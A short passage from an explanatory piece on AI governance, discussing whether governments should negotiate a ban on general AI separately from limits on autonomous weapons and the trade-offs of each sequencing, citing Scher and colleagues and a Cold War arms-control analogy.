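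Governments could negotiate the two limits separately, so that a failure in one set of talks would not end the other. They could also make military limits a condition for ending the ban instead of for starting it. Scher and colleagues say leaders may want to require progress on misuse and geopolitical instability before lifting the restrictions. Armies would then have to give up fewer narrow weapons at the start, and governments that wanted general AI would have a reason to settle the military questions. But those governments might leave the agreement, and armies would keep building autonomous weapons in the meantime, much as the superpowers kept adding warheads to their missiles after 1972.
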